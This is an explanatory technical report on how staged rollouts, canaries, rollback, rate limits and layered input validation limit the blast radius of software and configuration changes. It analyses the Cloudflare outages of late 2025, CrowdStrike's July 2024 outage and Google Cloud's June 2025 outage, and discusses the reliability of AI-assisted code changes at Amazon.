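# Staged Rollouts, Canaries and Rate Limits: Preventing Mass Failures in Software and AI Agents

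## What the controls are and how they limit damage

Large online services run the same software on thousands, sometimes millions, of machines, and their operators change it many times a day. Any change can contain a mistake. Because the machines are alike and take instructions from shared systems, a mistake that breaks one will often break the rest, sometimes before anyone notices. To guard against such mass failures, operators check a change before it goes out, release it gradually, compare the machines that have it with those that do not, reverse it if it causes problems, and cap how fast automated processes may act. These controls limit the blast radius, which is how much of a system, or how many people, one fault or action can harm before it stops.

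### How a change reaches every machine

The most familiar kind of change is a code release. Programmers edit the source code, and an automated pipeline builds it into a runnable program (a "binary"), tests it, and copies it to the live machines, which engineers call production. A configuration change alters the data or settings that running software reads, such as a timeout, a list of blocked addresses, or a switch that turns a feature on. In automated maintenance, programs adjust the system without a person starting each step, for instance by adding servers when traffic rises. Much of this maintenance also takes the form of configuration changes. According to Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius*, people and programs at the company make more than 100,000 configuration changes a day, many of them automated.

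Configuration usually travels much faster than code, because a running program can pick up new settings without anyone installing a new version. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes Configerator, a system that delivers an engineer's edit to more than a million servers within seconds. Over 99% of the company's thousands of services read settings from it. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, released new code to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic reversal if something looked wrong. But it had a system similar to Meta's that sent settings changes to most of the network within seconds, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that this was an underlying cause of two global outages in late 2025.

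Operators want this speed so that they can get security rules out ahead of attackers and reroute traffic before some servers overload. But the speed leaves no time to spot an error on a few machines before the error reaches all of them, and the same error can disable the internal tools that engineers need to find and undo it. The problem also occurs outside data centres. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

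### What sets off outages

The best-known figures on what triggers outages come from an appendix to *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), Google's handbook on running large services. *Results of Postmortem Analysis* tallies a sample of thousands of postmortems, the reports Google staff write after an outage to explain what happened and why, from 2010 to 2017. Staff record both the trigger and the root cause, and these figures cover the triggers. Code releases ("binary pushes") triggered 37% of the outages and configuration releases 31%, so Google's own releases set off about two thirds. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9% and data-processing pipelines 6%. Changes at service providers, gradual decay in performance, and capacity management triggered 5% each, and hardware 2%.

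A trigger is the event that starts an outage, while a root cause is the weakness that let the event do harm, and the two tallies look quite different. Software faults are the most common root cause at 41%, followed by failures in the development process at 20% and the behaviour of complex systems at 17%. Poor deployment planning accounts for 7%. A typical outage might combine a months-old defect in the code with a settings change that triggers it. Stopping either would have prevented the outage, so controls on releases can help even when the release was only the last step.

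The most recent outages in the sample are about nine years old, and they come from one company that was already unusually careful about releases. The percentages count all outages equally, whatever their size. The number of releases of each kind isn't given, so the 37% and 31% do not show whether a single code release is riskier than a single configuration change. Newer evidence points the same way but measures something else. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examines changes at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, where changes that followed an incident were 4.6 times likelier than other changes to target server configuration. That could mean that configuration causes many incidents, or only that engineers put their safeguards there.

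### Five controls

Before release, input validation automatically checks that a change is well formed and within sensible limits. For example, it can check that a file has the expected fields or that a timeout has not dropped below a workable value. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* argues for automating such checks because an organisation cannot fix its people and must instead make it hard for them to put a system in a dangerous state. A program can repeat the check whenever it reads new data, and it then needs a rule for handling bad data. It can fail stale and keep using the old data, fail open and carry on without the function that needed the data, or fail closed and stop serving. Since its outages, Cloudflare has preferred to fail stale wherever it can, using the "last known good" configuration, which is the most recent saved version that its operators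 believe works.

In a staged rollout, operators release a change to successively larger shares of machines or users, with a check between stages. The wait at each stage before the rollout may continue is called the bake time. Stages may follow geography, such as one data centre at a time, or type of customer. Bake time matters as much as stage size, because a rollout that moves through ten stages in ten seconds gives nobody a chance to react and is effectively a release to everyone.

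A canary, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas, also acts during release. It is the small part of the live system that receives a change first, so that faults appear there. All or a comparable part of the rest stays unchanged as the control group. Google defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. Without the evaluation, the deployment is only a first stage. In an example from Meta, an engineer changes a setting on one of the twelve servers that run a service, lets it run for a while, and finds that server's measurements worse than those of the other eleven. The engineer then removes the change, and only a twelfth of the incoming work is affected. Comparing the servers helps because anything that affects all twelve alike, such as a busy hour, does not count against the change.

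Rollback limits damage after harm has begun by returning a system to the version or settings it had before a change. An automatic rollback does this without waiting for a person. Rollback can work even when nobody yet understands the fault. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) notes that reverting a release usually relieves users much faster than writing and releasing a corrected version, though the defect remains. The means of rolling back must exist before it is needed. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) recommends a "big red button" for every risky action, and describes how Google once narrowly missed a major outage because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a change could spread. Rollback is one of several remedies. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025),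 engineers rolled back code in 8.9% of cases and configuration in 6.3%, and corrected or adjusted the configuration instead in 13.0%.

A rate limit caps how many actions a person, program or agent may take in a given time, whether or not a release is under way. A related control, the circuit breaker, stops an automated process when its activity or effects cross a threshold. Meta's release system has something similar. Meta tests configuration changes on one randomly chosen data centre region. It can withstand the loss of one region but not two, so if a change damages the test region, an automatic switch blocks any second attempt and alerts a person. The trade publication InfoQ lists isolation, staged rollout, validation and automated rollback as the principles that the largest cloud operators share. The list omits rate limits, probably because it covers how changes are released, and a runaway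 script can cause damage without a new release.

### Harm as exposure, failure rate and time

A rough formula ties the controls together:

harm ≈ share exposed × share of uses that fail × time until the fault stops

The share exposed is the fraction of users or traffic that receives the faulty change, and the failure rate is the fraction of their requests that fail. Multiplying these two fractions by the fault's duration gives the equivalent minutes of complete outage, so ten minutes in which half of all requests fail count as five.

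Google's *Canarying Releases* works through the first two factors with a simple web application whose new version fails 20% of requests. If the operators release it everywhere, the overall error rate is 20%. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, as a canary, the rate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. Suppose the operators take 30 minutes to notice the fault and revert the release. The full release then causes as many failures as 6 minutes of complete outage, and the canary as many as 18 seconds. At 1,000 requests a second, that is 360,000 failed requests for the full release and 18,000 for the canary. If the service is committed to answering 99.9% of requests over 30 days, its error budget, the amount of failure this commitment allows, is about 43 minutes of complete outage. The full release would use about 14% of that budget, and the canary less than 1%.

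Lower exposure limits the damage from a fault but also makes the fault harder to see in the overall error rate. In the example, a team that watches only the total could mistake a 1% error rate for ordinary noise and continue the rollout. Separate figures for the two versions make the fault obvious, since one is failing a fifth of its requests and the other almost none.

Google calls the model a starting point with clear flaws. It treats load as uniform and assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. Much of the result depends on the second assumption. With 5% exposure, the canary keeps its advantage unless the fault lasts twenty times as long. That margin looks less comfortable given the cases Sachto suggests teams plan for, such as a release that breaks a small set of requests and goes unnoticed for a day. A 1% error rate over 24 hours amounts to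 14.4 minutes of complete outage, more than twice the equivalent outage from the full release that someone stopped after half an hour.

A bad canary can also affect more of the system than the share that received the change. A canary and its control group often use the same databases and networks, so the canary can slow down or corrupt the part of the system that didn't receive the change. The formula also counts only failed requests. Google notes that this leaves out incidents such as data leaks, where a few seconds of exposure may do harm that a rollback can't reverse.

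Sachto divides the length of an outage into the time to detect, which ends when a person learns of the problem, and the time to repair, which ends when users are content again. Different measures shorten each part. A monitoring system that takes five minutes to process its logs adds five minutes to every outage before anyone can start work. Sachto also considers how often failures happen, since a service's total damage for the year depends on how many bad changes get through and how much harm each one does.

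| Control | When it acts | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Before release, and when a program reads new data | Number of bad changes that go live; with a safe fallback, the failure rate |
| Staged rollout | During release | Share exposed |
| Canary with a control group | During release | Time to detect, while few users are exposed |
| Rollback | After harm begins | Time to repair |
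| Rate limit or circuit breaker | Throughout operation | Speed at which exposure grows; time until the process halts |

A YouTube outage illustrates the formula. Walcer and colleagues describe a caching change that engineers were fairly sure was harmless but that crippled the whole service for 13 minutes. Exposure and failure rate were both close to 1, so the harm was about 13 minutes of complete outage. With a 5% canary and the same reaction time, the harm would have been equivalent to roughly 40 seconds of complete outage.

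The share exposed to a runaway process grows with every action it takes. If a faulty clean-up script deletes 100 accounts a minute and someone stops it after 20 minutes, 2,000 accounts are gone. With a cap of 5 deletions a minute, the loss would be 100 accounts. The cap does not fix the script, and it slows down correct work just as much.

A staged rollout can miss a latent fault, a deployed defect that does no harm until certain conditions occur. Such a fault caused crashes at Google on 12 June 2025. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), new code had gone out region by region without trouble because its faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change. When such a change came, with blank fields in it, the policy data spread worldwide within seconds rather than in stages, and the program crashed repeatedly in every region.

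The same quantities apply to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out tasks through tools, for example by running commands or calling other services. An agent's permission scope, the set of resources and actions it may use, limits how much it can expose to harm, and a rate limit controls how quickly that exposure can grow. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on keeping services running, with faults that include wrong port numbers and resource limits.

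## Deciding which changes must go out gradually

A staged rollout limits damage only from changes that go through it. Organisations often stage code releases but let other changes reach production by faster routes that few people think of as releases. Whoever sets up the rollout therefore has to list every route by which a change can reach a live machine and find the ones that skip the stages.

### Listing the routes

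The running software is the best place to start, because a list that starts from the release process will contain only the routes that process already covers. For each service, someone asks what it reads while it runs, where that material comes from, and which people or programs can alter it. The list should also record how fast each route delivers a change, how much of the system it reaches, and how to reverse it. These are the usual gaps:

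| Route | Usual reason for skipping the stages | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration data | Running software picks it up without a new release | One malformed file reaches every machine |
| Security signatures and detection rules | Attackers change their methods quickly | The same, and on a tight schedule that discourages testing |
| Feature switches and kill switches | Operators must be able to turn off a faulty function at once | Turning something off can run code that has never run before |
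| Customer settings | Customers expect their edits to work immediately | An unusual setting triggers a latent fault in software that all customers share |
| Scheduled jobs | No person starts them, so nobody sees a change | A job's output changes when its inputs do, even if its own code stays the same |
| Permissions and certificates | Staff regard them as administration | Other programs lose access, or suddenly see more than they expect |

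The last two rows are easy to miss. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage that February to a recurring task its engineers had written to make changes safer. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) describes a fault in how some of Cloudflare's security certificates were bundled, which broke connections to some websites twice within about a week.

### The Cloudflare outages of November and December 2025

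In 2025 Cloudflare released code in stages but sent settings to its whole network within seconds. Its Bot Management product uses a model to score how likely each website visit is to come from an automated program. The model reads a "feature file" that lists the traits it looks at. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to every machine.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see a second set of tables. The query did not specify which set to read, so it began to list features more than once. The file normally held about 60 features. The software that read it accepted at most 200, so that it could reserve memory in advance, and the new file exceeded that limit. The software had no code to handle this error, so it crashed. Visitors to customers' websites then saw error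 pages, because their traffic passed through this software.

Engineers were making the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This gave no protection, because the file built from the database still went everywhere at once. It also made the failure harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one when it ran on an old part, so the network kept failing and recovering. Staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. A staged rollout protects users only if it also covers whatever the change produces downstream.

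Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. Engineers were not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37. They stopped new copies of it at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30, though the last services recovered only at 17:06. By this timeline, the serious failure lasted about three hours, but Cloudflare later put it at about two hours and ten minutes without explaining the difference. The company did not give the exact share of traffic affected, but said no other outage in more than six years had stopped most of its core traffic. Customers on an older version of the software saw no error pages, but that version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned real people away.

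The December outage began with a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers wanted the company's firewall to inspect larger requests, so they raised the amount it could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. While rolling this change out gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. No customer depended on the tool, so they turned it off using the global configuration system.

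Cloudflare turned it off by applying a kill switch to a rule whose job was to run other rules, which nobody had done before. Some of its servers still ran an older version of its software, which failed when it tried to read the skipped rule's missing results. The bug had gone undetected for many years. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, described the trigger as a seemingly innocent change that happened to be global.

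The failure began at 08:47 on 5 December. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12, 25 minutes after the failure began. It affected customers who were on the older software and used a standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, and nearly every request to their sites failed. The harm was therefore equivalent to about 7 minutes of complete outage (0.28 × 25).

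After its November outage, Cloudflare promised to stop single updates from spreading so widely. Seventeen days later the work was unfinished, and the company froze changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

### Code Orange and Snapstone

Cloudflare announced a repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", on 19 December 2025 and gave it priority over all its other work. The programme had three aims: controlled rollouts for every configuration change that spreads across the network, sensible behaviour when a component fails, and faster emergency access for staff.

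The company extended health-mediated deployment, the method it already used for code, to configuration. Each team that owns a service must define which measurements show whether a release has succeeded or failed, how the rollout proceeds, and what to do if it goes wrong. A shared toolkit then carries out that plan automatically.

Engineers could already use this method to release configuration before the outages, but each team had to do much of the work itself, and few parts of the network used it consistently. Snapstone, a system Cloudflare built during the programme, removes most of that work. It packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback by default. Teams can decide what counts as one package, such as a data file like the one in the November outage or a switch like the one in December's. Cloudflare reported on 1 May 2026 that the programme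 was complete, about a month after its target date.

Cloudflare says that most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, which means some still do. It also says that Snapstone would now catch a repeat of the November fault after it had affected a small percentage of traffic. This is the company's assessment of its own fix, but it is plausible because a file that crashes the software does so as soon as a machine loads it. The remaining weakness is that a team has to bring each type of change into Snapstone, and any route that nobody has listed stays as fast and unguarded as before.

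### The case for fast security updates

Cloudflare had good reasons for its fast route. Operators of malicious bots change their behaviour to evade detection, so a detection file that takes a day to spread is a day out of date when it arrives. The React flaw was more urgent. TechInformed reports that React's developers gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0, because it let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Once such a flaw is public, customers remain open to attack until a protective rule reaches them, and data theft, unlike an outage, cannot be reversed. Speed also helps to correct mistakes. In December, the reversal reached the whole network in about a minute.

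Suppose, as an invented failure rate, that one fast update in 1,000 causes an outage like December's, equivalent to 7 minutes of complete failure. The expected loss is then 0.42 seconds of complete failure per update. If staging delays each update by 12 minutes on average, it is worthwhile only when a minute without the update does less than about 1/1,700 of the harm of a minute of complete failure. Delaying a rule that blocks an attack already under way could easily do more harm than that. Delaying most other changes does no harm, so staging them is better however rare the failures are. An operator would have to estimate the actual failure rate from its own records.

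Neither of Cloudflare's outages came from a change that had to be instant. In December, the urgent change was the larger inspection size, which was already going out gradually. TechInformed reports that rules to block attacks on the React flaw had also gone out. The change that broke the network turned off an internal tool. In November, the file carried security information, but Cloudflare says that if the software had fallen back on safe default values, customers would at worst have lost some real-time tuning of bot detection. Cloudflare sent both changes out fast because it did so with all changes of that kind, whatever their urgency.

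A failed security update also weakens security. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask after the November outage, including whether staff had rerouted traffic in an emergency or moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone planned to undo those workarounds.

Operators who accept the need for speed can still reduce the risk in several ways, each at a price.

Stages can be very short, because automatic monitoring detected the problem within about three minutes in both outages. Suppose a security update goes to 1% of the network, then 10%, then 50%, then everywhere, with a five-minute bake time at each stage. The last customers wait 15 minutes for the update, and the average customer waits about 12. If December's change had gone out this way and a program had reversed it after the first stage, the harm would have been equivalent to less than one second of complete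 outage instead of 7 minutes.

Watching a change for five minutes reveals only obvious, immediate faults, so a fault that affects few requests or appears only at a certain hour will get through. If a file changes every five minutes, several versions will also be rolling out at once, and engineers must know which version each machine has. Quick automatic checks will sometimes halt a good update, leaving customers without its protection while someone investigates. The order of the stages also determines who is protected first. For some services, Cloudflare now updates free customers first, and if security rules follow the same order, paying customers will get new protections last.

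For changes that cannot wait even 15 minutes, an operator can keep a separate emergency route that skips the stages and logs who used it and why. Staff can practise using it regularly, and a useful drill covers each kind of change that the route can carry. In December, Cloudflare's staff followed the written procedure for a kill switch they had used in earlier incidents, but nobody had tried it on that type of rule before.

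Engineers also need emergency access to the controls. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers away from tools they needed, and only a few people could bypass them. The company has since built backup logins for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Such drills take a lot of staff time, and each extra person with emergency access gives attackers another account to steal. Staff may also be tempted to call ordinary changes emergencies when the normal route feels slow, which is the main reason to keep a log of emergency access and review it.

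Finally, a provider can let customers choose when they receive an update. A hospital might update a few machines immediately and the rest a day later, while a bank under attack might want the update everywhere at once. This helps only if the choice covers every kind of update, and CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was of a kind that customers could not delay. The provider must support several versions at once. Some customers will choose the longest delay and forget about it, leaving themselves open to flaws that attackers already know, and small organisations may have nobody who can judge the risk. Letting customers choose the timing suits software on their own computers better than a shared network like Cloudflare's. Cloudflare plans a narrower choice, letting customers of some services decide whether those services fail open or fail closed.

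### Changes written with AI tools

Code that engineers write with AI tools usually goes through the same release process as other code, but it deserves separate treatment because the tools change how much code arrives and what kinds of mistakes it contains. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, which found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code. CodeRabbit, a code review company, has a commercial interest in that result, and its count includes problems of every severity. But even a smaller difference matters when the number of changes is also growing.

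Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in a single week in early March 2026, including six hours when shoppers could not check out or see prices, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details* gives figures from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the causes. By this account, the larger failure came on 5 March, when a change that had bypassed the company's formal documentation and approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders.

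According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon disputed the story, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval rules for engineers who use AI. In that one incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

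Outsiders cannot determine how much AI contributed. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that an early version of a meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon's rebuttals have also met some scepticism. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, noted that this was Amazon's second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks. The first concerned an outage involving Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro.

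The accounts of the approval rule may be less contradictory than they sound. NDTV describes a temporary policy covering about 335 critical systems, under which engineers need two people to review any change and must document it in an internal tool. That would add approvals for both AI-assisted and hand-written code, and Amazon denied only a rule aimed at AI users. Amazon concedes that its systems let one engineer's mistake have a wider effect than it should have. An approval rule does not reduce that blast radius once a mistake has got through.

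One advantage of human approval over staged release is that a reviewer can stop a bad change before it affects any customer. This matters most when the harm is irreversible, as when a change deletes data. Reviewers also notice problems that automated tests miss. Nolan reports a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI-written solutions that had passed a well-known automated test.

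But approval works only if the reviewer spots the problem. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop reviewing the code. An executive at CodeRabbit described AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the company's database. In Amazon's account of its own incident, the AI tool only gave advice to an engineer, and the mistake still reached the live system.

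Catching problems in review gets harder as the number of changes grows. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of every 100 problems, and AI tools double the number of changes while each change contains 1.7 times as many problems. Every 100 problems become 340, and reviewers must catch 94% of them to let through the same 20 as before. The extra work falls on senior engineers, and nearly 30% of those in a 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them.

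Staged release can catch a fault even when nobody understands the change. To prevent Cloudflare's crash in November, a reviewer of the database permissions would have needed to know about a careless query in a different product, whereas a first stage would have shown the crash to someone who knew about neither. However, some customers are still affected by the fault first, and quiet errors, such as slightly wrong prices, can pass every stage if nobody measures them. So approval suits changes that are hard to reverse or whose errors the measurements would miss, but every change should go out gradually, even if a senior engineer has approved it.

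Cloudflare also uses AI tools to check every proposed code change against a written set of engineering rules, including one that forbids the pattern behind the November crash. Changes that break a rule get extra human review. The company believes the rules would have prevented both outages if they had existed earlier. Automated checks cost less than review by senior engineers, but they cover only mistakes that someone has already written a rule against.

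A special approval rule for AI-written changes may soon have little meaning because it would apply to nearly everything. Anthropic, which develops AI models, told Nolan that AI generates between 70% and 90% of its code. Operators would do better to label changes by how engineers produced them and compare how often each group has to be reversed. If AI-assisted changes fail more often, operators can give them smaller first stages or longer bake times. The labels will be imprecise, because many changes mix human and AI work.

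### Checklist for an exemption

These questions apply to any proposed or existing route that skips the stages. If any question lacks a good answer, the change should go out gradually.

1. Who would suffer, and how, if this change arrived 15 minutes late? The answer should name a particular attack or failure. "It is a security change" is not enough, since Cloudflare could have said the same of its testing tool.
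2. How much of the system could one bad change reach before anyone could react? A setting that affects only the customer who edits it is easier to exempt, provided the software that reads it can handle unusual values.
3. What does the receiving software do with a file that is empty, malformed or too large? Someone should have tested this recently. If the software crashes, the route should not be exempt.
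4. Does the exemption cover everything the change will produce, including files that other programs build from its results?
5. Would short stages do instead, each a little longer than monitoring needs to detect an obvious failure?
6. Can staff reverse the change as fast as it spreads, using tools that still work when the service is down?
7. Have staff practised this kind of change on this route?
8. Does each use leave a record of who made the change and why, and does someone outside the team read those records? If routine changes keep turning up there, the normal route is probably too slow and needs fixing.
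9. When does the exemption expire, and who has to argue for renewing it?

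## Checking data and configuration before they are used

Input validation can stop a bad change before it reaches any live machine, whereas even a careful staged rollout exposes some users to it. A program can usually check a file in seconds, so there is time to check even urgent changes that skip the staged rollout. Operators can therefore run several checks, starting with the simplest and ending with the most realistic.

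### The layers of validation

Suppose an online shop keeps its delivery charges in a file that its checkout program reads. Each line holds a country code, a maximum weight and a price.

Format and type checks confirm that the file has three entries on every line and a number for every weight and price. Such mistakes are common even at large companies. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, cite a Facebook finding that 42% of the configuration errors behind its high-impact incidents were "obvious" ones such as typos. Maurer's *Fail at Scale* (2015), an account of Facebook's practices, recommends storing settings in a format that declares each field's type, so that a tool can reject a word where a number belongs.

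Range and size checks catch errors such as a price of minus 5 or 90,000, an empty file, or a file too long for the checkout program to hold. The limits must match those of the program that reads the data. A size check would have caught Cloudflare's oversized bot-detection file in November 2025, but only if its limit had been set to the reading software's own maximum.

Checks on meaning compare the file with the rest of the system. Every country code should appear in the shop's list of countries, and every country the shop delivers to should have a price. An unchanged file can start failing these checks, for example when the shop begins delivering to a new country, so they have to run whenever the file or the rest of the system changes.

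A difference check compares the new version with the one in use. If a normal update to a price list changes 5 of its 200 lines and today's changes 180, the system holds the file until a person reviews it. This works even if nobody knows the correct prices, but it also delays legitimate changes, such as an annual price rise, and lets through a single wrong digit. A fault that changes a few lines in each update stays under the threshold each time, so it helps to compare the file with a week-old copy as well.

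A trial load uses the production program to load and use the data on a test machine. For example, the checkout program would load the new charges and price some sample orders. If live machines run three versions of the program, the trial needs to include all three.

Operators can run the quick checks when someone saves a change and do the trial load just before release. Each machine should repeat the format and size checks when it reads the file, because data can get damaged in transit or reach a version of the program that nobody tested.

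### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sends detection rules separately as data files, and in July 2024 it released these without the stages. On Windows, part of the sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a crash there takes down the whole computer.

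CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to version 7.11 of the sensor, released that February. This version introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. Engineers write a rule of this type by filling in fields with patterns to look for. The type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

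An engineer can also put a wildcard in a field, which matches any value, so the sensor doesn't need to look at the value. The automated tests during development all had a wildcard in field 21. The four rules of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April did too, which is why those rules did no harm.

On 19 July the company released two more rule files, one of which had a real pattern in field 21. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC. The validator, the program that checks rule files before release, had passed the file because the definition it checked against allowed 21 fields. After the release, the next time Windows notified a sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20.

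The sensor lacked a bounds check, which compares an item's position with the length of the list before reading the item. The sensor therefore read whatever came after the list in memory and treated it as the address of some text. The code confirmed that the address was not blank, but the address pointed to no valid memory, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from it. CrowdStrike had designed this part of the sensor to recover from errors in rule files, but a program cannot recover from an invalid memory read inside the kernel. With a bounds check, the sensor could have skipped the rule and left the computer running.

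CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. That protected computers that connected later, but not those that had already crashed. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

Any one of several checks could have prevented the outage, including a comparison of the two numbers when CrowdStrike built the sensor. A trial load is the strongest candidate because it would have worked even though nobody knew about the mismatch. If staff had put the new file on one Windows machine and opened a named pipe, that machine would have crashed. The test had to include opening a pipe because a machine that only loaded the file would have kept running until the next time a pipe was opened.

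CrowdStrike says it released the rules because of its tests in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of earlier releases. The tests and the earlier releases all had the same wildcard in the same field, so four successes were little better evidence than one. The validator took its number from the same definition that produced the engineers' form, so it could not detect an error in that definition. CrowdStrike does not say why the bounds check was missing.

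The company's remedies add a check at nearly every point where one was absent:

- When CrowdStrike builds the sensor, a tool now compares the number of fields with the number of values supplied. The company wrote this check on the day of the outage and had it in use by 27 July. It found no other rule type with a mismatch.
- Engineers added the bounds check on 25 July and corrected the number of values to 21, with both fixes due on all Windows versions from 7.11 onwards by 9 August.
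- A better validator, due by 19 August, compares each rule with the values that the sensor really supplies. CrowdStrike also changed the validator to accept only a wildcard in field 21.
- Automated tests now put a real pattern in every field, and every new rule goes through testing. Previously, CrowdStrike had tested a rule of each type when it created the type and relied on the validator after that.
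- New rules go to a canary and then to successively larger groups, with a bake time after each step. Customers can choose when and where to receive them.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google's outage a year later began with data that a much simpler check might have caught. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report. The program that failed, Service Control, checks requests to Google's cloud services against policies and against quotas on how much each customer may use. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own database, but policy data spreads to all regions within seconds.

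The quota check that Google added to Service Control on 29 May contained the latent fault described earlier. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields arrived and triggered the fault. The new code could not handle the missing values, so it crashed, and it crashed again each time it restarted and read the same policy. According to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google first attributed the outage to an invalid automated quota update, which suggests that a program produced the bad data.

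A format check that required those fields to hold a value would probably have rejected the policy, unless other policies could legitimately leave them blank. Google does not say whether any check ran on the data before it spread. A trial load of the policy would also have caught the problem. Google had tested the new code with old policies, and CrowdStrike had tested its sensor with old rules. In both cases, the code first processed the new data on live machines.

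A feature flag turns on new code for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. Google says a flag would have caught the fault in staging, but that is true only if someone had also tried a policy with blank fields while the code was on for just those few projects. Otherwise the code would have been turned on everywhere without incident, and the same policy could have caused the same outage later.

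Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had turned off the new code in every region using its built-in "red button". Recovery took longer in the largest regions, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of them, because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded a database by all reading from it at once. Google had not made them wait for random and increasing intervals before trying again. The mass restart would not have happened if the program had rejected the policy without crashing. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and MailChimp among the companies affected.

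Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default, and to improve its testing for errors like this one. It also promised to copy global data in stages, with time to validate it, even where there is a business reason to copy it everywhere at once, and to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open.

The table shows how the layers would have fared in these two outages. The entries are inferences from the companies' accounts.

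| Check | CrowdStrike rule file | Google policy data |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | Would have passed it | Would probably have caught the blank fields |
| Range and size | Would have passed it | Would probably have passed it |
| Meaning | Would have caught it by counting the values that the sensor supplied | Might have caught it, depending on what the blank fields referred to |
| Difference from the last version | Would have caught it by flagging the first real pattern in field 21 | Might have caught it, if such blanks were new |
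| Trial load and use | Would have crashed a test machine | Would have crashed a test copy of the program |
| Check on reading | A bounds check would have prevented the crash | Handling the missing value would have prevented the crash |

### What a program should do with bad data

When a check rejects a file, the program doesn't get the new data, so its developers have to decide in advance what it should do next. If they don't, the program tends to crash, which is usually the worst outcome.

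Most configuration should fail stale, meaning that the system keeps the old settings when an update is invalid. Maurer writes that Facebook's system does this and alerts the operators, because old settings are generally better for users than errors. CrowdStrike's outage supports this view. The July update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so if a sensor had kept the previous file, the only loss would have been some of that information.

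To fail stale, a program needs a last known good copy that survives a restart. It must count a new file as good only after using it successfully. CrowdStrike's file loaded without trouble and caused the crash only when the sensor used it, so a program that saved every file it could load would have saved the broken one. A safer design records that a trial of the new file has begun and, after a restart, returns to the old file if the trial never finished.

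Old data can also be dangerous. If a list of cancelled passwords stops updating, a dismissed employee can still log in. Such data needs an age limit, after which the program stops relying on it, and the limit should be much shorter for cancelled passwords than for delivery charges.

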